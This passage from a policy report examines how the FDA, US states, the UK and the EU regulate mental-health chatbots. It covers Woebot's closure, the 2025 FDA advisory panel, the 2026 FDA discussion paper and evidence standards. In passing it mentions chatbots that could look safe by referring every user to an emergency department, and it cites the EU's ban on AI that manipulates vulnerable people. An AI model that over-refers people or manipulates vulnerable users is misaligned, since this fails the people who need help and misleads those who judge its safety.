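| "Helps you walk 8,000 steps a day" | Not a device | It encourages a healthy habit and mentions no disease |
| "A chatbot to help you unwind after a stressful day" | Wellness product, if the risk is low | Managing stress is a wellness use, but treating an anxiety disorder is not |
| "Treats depression" | Medical device | It promises to treat a disease, so the maker needs FDA authorisation |

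The stress-relief chatbot is the hardest to classify, because some of its users will be depressed. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI told an FDA advisory meeting in November 2025 that wellness chatbots such as Ash can remain low-risk under existing policy. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, replied in effect that the categories overlap, because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Her argument is stronger for chatbots than for older wellness products such as relaxation recordings, because a chatbot has to respond to whatever the user types.

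Disclaimers such as those for Google Health Coach and ChatGPT Health also help to keep products outside the rules, because the law mostly depends on what a company promises. But the danger depends on how people use the product, and Stanford HAI, a research institute, cites a survey in which 24% of 2,000 American adults had used language models for mental health. *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (Singh, Vecchione and colleagues, 2025) argues that everyday use of this kind complicates the idea of intended use.

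### Woebot's route to closure

Woebot, the scripted CBT chatbot, shows what it can cost a company to make a medical claim. In 2017, Kathleen Fitzpatrick, Alison Darcy and Molly Vierhile published a trial in which 70 people aged 18 to 28 got either Woebot or an e-book about depression for two weeks. Depression fell more with Woebot, with an effect size of 0.44, but anxiety fell in both groups. The result was promising but not enough to establish that Woebot treats depression. With about 35 people in each group, a trial can reliably detect only effects of about

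$$d \approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{2}{35}} \approx 0.67$$

or more, and two weeks is a short time in the course of a depression. Darcy had also founded the company that made Woebot.

The company offered its consumer app as a wellness product and developed a separate prescription version for postpartum depression. In 2021, the FDA gave that version a "breakthrough" designation, which offers closer contact with reviewers and faster review. Such a designation is not an authorisation, and GAO warns that it doesn't guarantee one. (Two companies currently advertise one for their chatbots.)

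Woebot never got its authorisation, and the company shut the app down on 30 June 2025, after about 1.5 million people had used it. Darcy told the health news site STAT that the main reason was the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. She also said that AI was advancing faster than the FDA, which had not worked out how to regulate the language models she wanted to use.

This is the founder's account, and the company may also have had trouble finding a workable business. The result was still perverse, because a chatbot whose designers could check its replies in advance left the market, while people could still take the same problems to general-purpose chatbots that had never been through a comparable review. That could be as much a reason for the FDA to ask more of the remaining chatbots as to have accepted weaker evidence from Woebot.

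### The therapy chatbot put to the panel

Four months later, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, what evidence it should require for a generative AI therapy chatbot. The agency had by then authorised more than 1,200 AI devices, none of which used generative AI for mental health, according to its *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025).

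The panel considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression who were not seeing a therapist. *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel* (Craven, 2025) describes the example patient, who has bouts of tearfulness and does not want to see a therapist but is willing to try treatment at home. The FDA then asked what would change if the chatbot were available without a prescription, also made the diagnosis, treated several conditions, or had users aged 21 or younger. The chair ruled general-purpose chatbots outside the scope of the meeting, so the panel's advice does not directly address the products that most people use.

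The panel wanted trials to use tougher comparisons than a waitlist and to exclude as few people as possible. It also wanted researchers to measure how well people function in daily life and how often the chatbot misses a safety event, in addition to the usual depression score. None of the trials of Therabot, Kai and ChatMind would fully meet that standard. For example, Therabot's trial compared it only with a waitlist, and students with acute suicidal thoughts could not take part in Kai's.

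For sale without a prescription, the panel member Ray Dorsey wanted "years of safety data across thousands of individuals". That may sound excessive, but rare harms are hard to rule out. If researchers followed 3,000 people and saw no serious harm, the upper 95% confidence limit for the true rate would still be about

$$\frac{3}{3000} = \frac{1}{1000}$$

Dorsey expected hundreds of thousands of users. Among 300,000, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 300 people seriously harmed.

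The panel also recommended labels that identify the product as an AI, explain what it is for and when to seek other help, disclose privacy terms and costs, and warn against excessive use. But Zuckerman doubted that people who avoid therapy would heed the warnings, and panel member Thomas Maddox argued that reminders can't overcome people's tendency to trust a machine. Maddox suggested that regulators may need to restrict what the software can do.

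Panel members insisted most on a route to human help. Omer Liran, a physician on the panel, pointed out that a chatbot doesn't call the emergency services if someone may harm themselves, so the patient has to seek help. Wayne Goodman, a psychiatrist, wanted regular reports on any patient he had prescribed the chatbot. Liran also asked how to stop companies from promising human oversight and then hiring too few people. Adequate staffing is a practical problem as well as a legal one, because in the Therabot trial staff intervened 28 times among 106 users.

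The panel was even more cautious about children and young people. It called for large trials in them, designs suited to their stage of development, limits on use and continuous clinical oversight. It was very uncomfortable with any version that a young person could use without a clinician. The chair, Ami Bhatt, said, "Our committee is so concerned that we don't know what to say." She also called young people's lack of access to care incredibly unfair.

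The panel wanted companies to watch after release for declining performance, overuse and gradual expansion into new uses, and to give patients and clinicians a clear way to report harm. Speakers disagreed about who should test the chatbots. Nicholas Jacobson, who led the development of Therabot, thought developers should test their own while the FDA audited the process. MIT researchers wanted companies to let outsiders run tests with simulated patients. Outside testing would be a useful check on companies that have a reason to overlook bad results, although it would not show how real patients were doing.

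### The August 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a 30-page discussion paper about generative AI in all kinds of medical devices. The paper is not guidance, changes no policy and does not address whether the FDA would need new legal powers, according to the agency's web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, says that formal rules could be months or years away.

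The paper did not set up a pilot programme either. The FDA did announce a digital-health pilot called TEMPO in December 2025, which includes behavioural health. Selected manufacturers can supply devices to some Medicare patients and collect data on the results without the FDA enforcing certain requirements. But TEMPO covers digital devices in general and is not specific to generative AI, and taking part does not mean a device is authorised.

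The fullest account of the paper is Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from a consultancy that helps companies apply to the FDA. The proposed approach starts by judging the risk of each function on two scales: how far the software directs or takes an action, from offering general information to acting entirely on its own, and how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong answer. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low-risk, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital is high-risk, even though the software only gives advice in both cases.

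Adding "talk to your doctor" to a firm recommendation does not make it less directive. Reviewers would consider realistic conversations, since a chat that begins with general information can drift into telling someone what to do. They would also count unnecessary referrals as failures, so a company couldn't make a chatbot look safe by having it send everyone to the emergency department.

A developer would then test the finished product, not just the language model inside it. The tests would cover ten areas, including recognising emergencies, staying within the product's purpose, admitting uncertainty and asking for missing information. Tests such as SIM-VAIL and K-Bench could inform this step if researchers ran them on finished apps. After that would come one or more checks closer to real use, in rising order of rigour:

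1. run the chatbot on past patients' questions
2. run it alongside normal care without showing anyone its answers
3. have trained actors play patients
4. have clinicians judge its handling of real cases
5. follow real patients forward in time, sometimes in a randomised trial.

The FDA suggests that not every device would need the last step. A chatbot that claims to treat depression would, however, because the earlier steps can show that its replies are sensible, but only a comparison with other patients can show that it makes people less depressed. In the Limbic Care trial, symptoms improved in the app group, but no more than in the workbook group.

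### More than 500 comments

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Much of the disagreement is about who should carry the burden of proof, and when.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales in principle but asks for objective criteria and worked examples, so that similar products get similar treatment. It also objects to treating a tool as riskier simply because patients use it. That objection is reasonable for a chatbot that helps someone prepare for an appointment, but the FDA is concerned that patients often can't check an answer, a problem participants in the Oxford experiment had.

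Groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to be responsible for safety and performance, because developers are best placed to evaluate their own products (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). When people use an AI health coach at home, there is often no doctor to hold responsible. The American Medical Association had already sent letters to Congress in April asking for strict safeguards on mental-health chatbots (Pennic, 2026, *The AI Therapy Crisis*).

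The paper's most important question may be whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy with a commercial interest in the answer, strongly favours this. It argues that a trial tests one version of a product at one moment, while monitoring can detect failures nobody predicted. It also argues that the cost of trials can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. The cases of Tessa and Woebot give its argument some support. For example, monitoring might have caught the change in Tessa's software.

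Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen disagreed at the 2025 meeting, arguing that the FDA too often approves products first and evaluates the problems later, and that a company could use its authorisation to shield itself from people it had harmed. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, writes that the FDA has offered this kind of bargain before but has been reluctant to make it. Industry may also resist the monitoring half of the bargain. In an earlier round of comments reported by Healthcare Dive, the trade group AdvaMed opposed a universal monitoring requirement for AI devices.

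Monitoring is a poor substitute for a trial when failures are rare or hard to see. One option in the paper is for clinicians to review a sample of real conversations. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 goes dangerously wrong and clinicians read 1,000 chosen at random. Their chance of finding even one dangerous conversation is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{1000} \approx 0.095$$

or less than one in ten. Software that picks out suspicious conversations would improve the odds, but only for problems it can recognise. Nor can any review of conversations show whether users are recovering faster than they would have done without the chatbot. A sensible compromise would be to require a trial for any claim to treat a disease, and to use monitoring to check that later versions remain as safe and effective.

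Covington points out, though, that the paper doesn't explain which generative AI functions count as devices, which leaves the question open for most coaches. A company that avoids medical claims may therefore never have to place its chatbot on either scale.

### State, UK and EU rules

US states have not waited for the FDA. Their laws differ mainly in whether they ban a service or regulate how a chatbot behaves:

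| Place | In force | What the rules forbid or require |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | August 2025 | Forbids offering therapy through AI without a licensed professional. Therapists can use AI for administrative and support tasks, but it can't conduct therapy with clients. |
| Nevada | July 2025 | Forbids companies from claiming that AI can provide mental health care, or from offering AI programmed to do a professional's work. |
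| Utah | May 2025 | Allows mental-health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI. Restricts advertising and the sale of users' data. |
| California | January 2026 | Requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for suicidal users and, for known minors, to suggest a break every three hours. |
| UK | Device rules since 2002, stronger monitoring since June 2025 | Requires software with a medical purpose to meet device standards. Makers must monitor it and report serious incidents. |
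| EU | Device rules since 2021, chatbot disclosure since August 2026 | Usually requires outside review of software that treats a disease. Chatbots must disclose that they are AI. |

Illinois's law is the strictest of the state laws, but it may most restrict the companies that are open about their purpose. In September 2025, the Associated Press reported that people in Illinois who downloaded Ash saw a message that the law had banned apps like it while leaving other chatbots unregulated. The complaint is self-interested, but the weakness is real, because a ban on AI therapy does little for people who confide in a chatbot that nobody calls a therapist.

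California's law comes closer to solving this because it applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs, whether or not their makers mention health. A second California law bars AI from implying that it is a licensed health professional. But companies don't have to prove that their crisis procedures work. From July 2027, they must report how many times they referred users to crisis services. The dispute over ChatGPT's referrals in the Raine case shows why that number is a weak measure of safety.

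Utah's law has the opposite gap, because it doesn't require evidence that the chatbot helps. It requires companies to be honest about what the chatbot is and to protect users' data, and it gives them some legal protection if they document their safety testing. It doesn't cover chatbots that only give scripted replies, which is reasonable because they are much easier to check. These state laws may not all survive, since a December 2025 executive order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy.

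In the UK and the EU, as in the United States, the maker's stated purpose largely decides whether software is a medical device, and lifestyle apps generally fall outside device rules. In Great Britain, makers of many lower-risk devices can still self-declare that their products meet the standards, whereas EU rules more often require an outside check. The EU's AI Act does cover some wellness chatbots. Besides requiring disclosure, it forbids AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm. It will also impose stricter duties on AI in many medical devices, although the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay these duties by a year, to August 2028.

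### What the evidence standards leave out

Laws and regulators often leave the details of good evidence to professional bodies and researchers. CHART, a checklist that an international group published in 2025, covers studies of chatbots that give health advice. Its 12 items ask researchers to report, among other things, which model they used, how they worded their questions and how they judged the answers. These details would make it easier to see why two tests of the same chatbot disagree, as when reporters got different answers about replacing chloride. But CHART covers how studies are reported, so a study can follow the whole checklist without involving any patients. Readers of such a study still won't know whether people would understand the advice, act on it or be better off.

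In a November 2025 health advisory, the American Psychological Association addressed chatbot users more directly. It advised them not to rely on chatbots or wellness apps for psychotherapy, and asked developers to prevent unhealthy dependence, protect privacy and add safeguards for young people. It also called for randomised trials and long-term studies, but didn't specify how good the results would have to be before it changed its advice. For someone who can't get a therapist, the relevant comparison may be with a workbook or no help at all, and a chatbot could be better than either even if it is worse than good therapy.

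The UK's *Evidence Standards Framework for Digital Health Technologies*, from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), is the most demanding of these standards. It sorts products by what they do, with stronger evidence expected for those that treat a condition than for those that promote good health. Companies should show benefits against a relevant comparison, estimate costs and agree on a plan for tracking performance after release. A health service could use the framework to reject a chatbot that has only been shown to work better than a waitlist.

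However, NICE wrote the framework for products that the health service might buy, and last revised it substantially in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. The framework doesn't set an acceptable rate of missed crises or specify how to test a chatbot that can discuss any subject. It also doesn't cover a free companion app that a teenager downloads, because no health service has to decide whether to pay for it.
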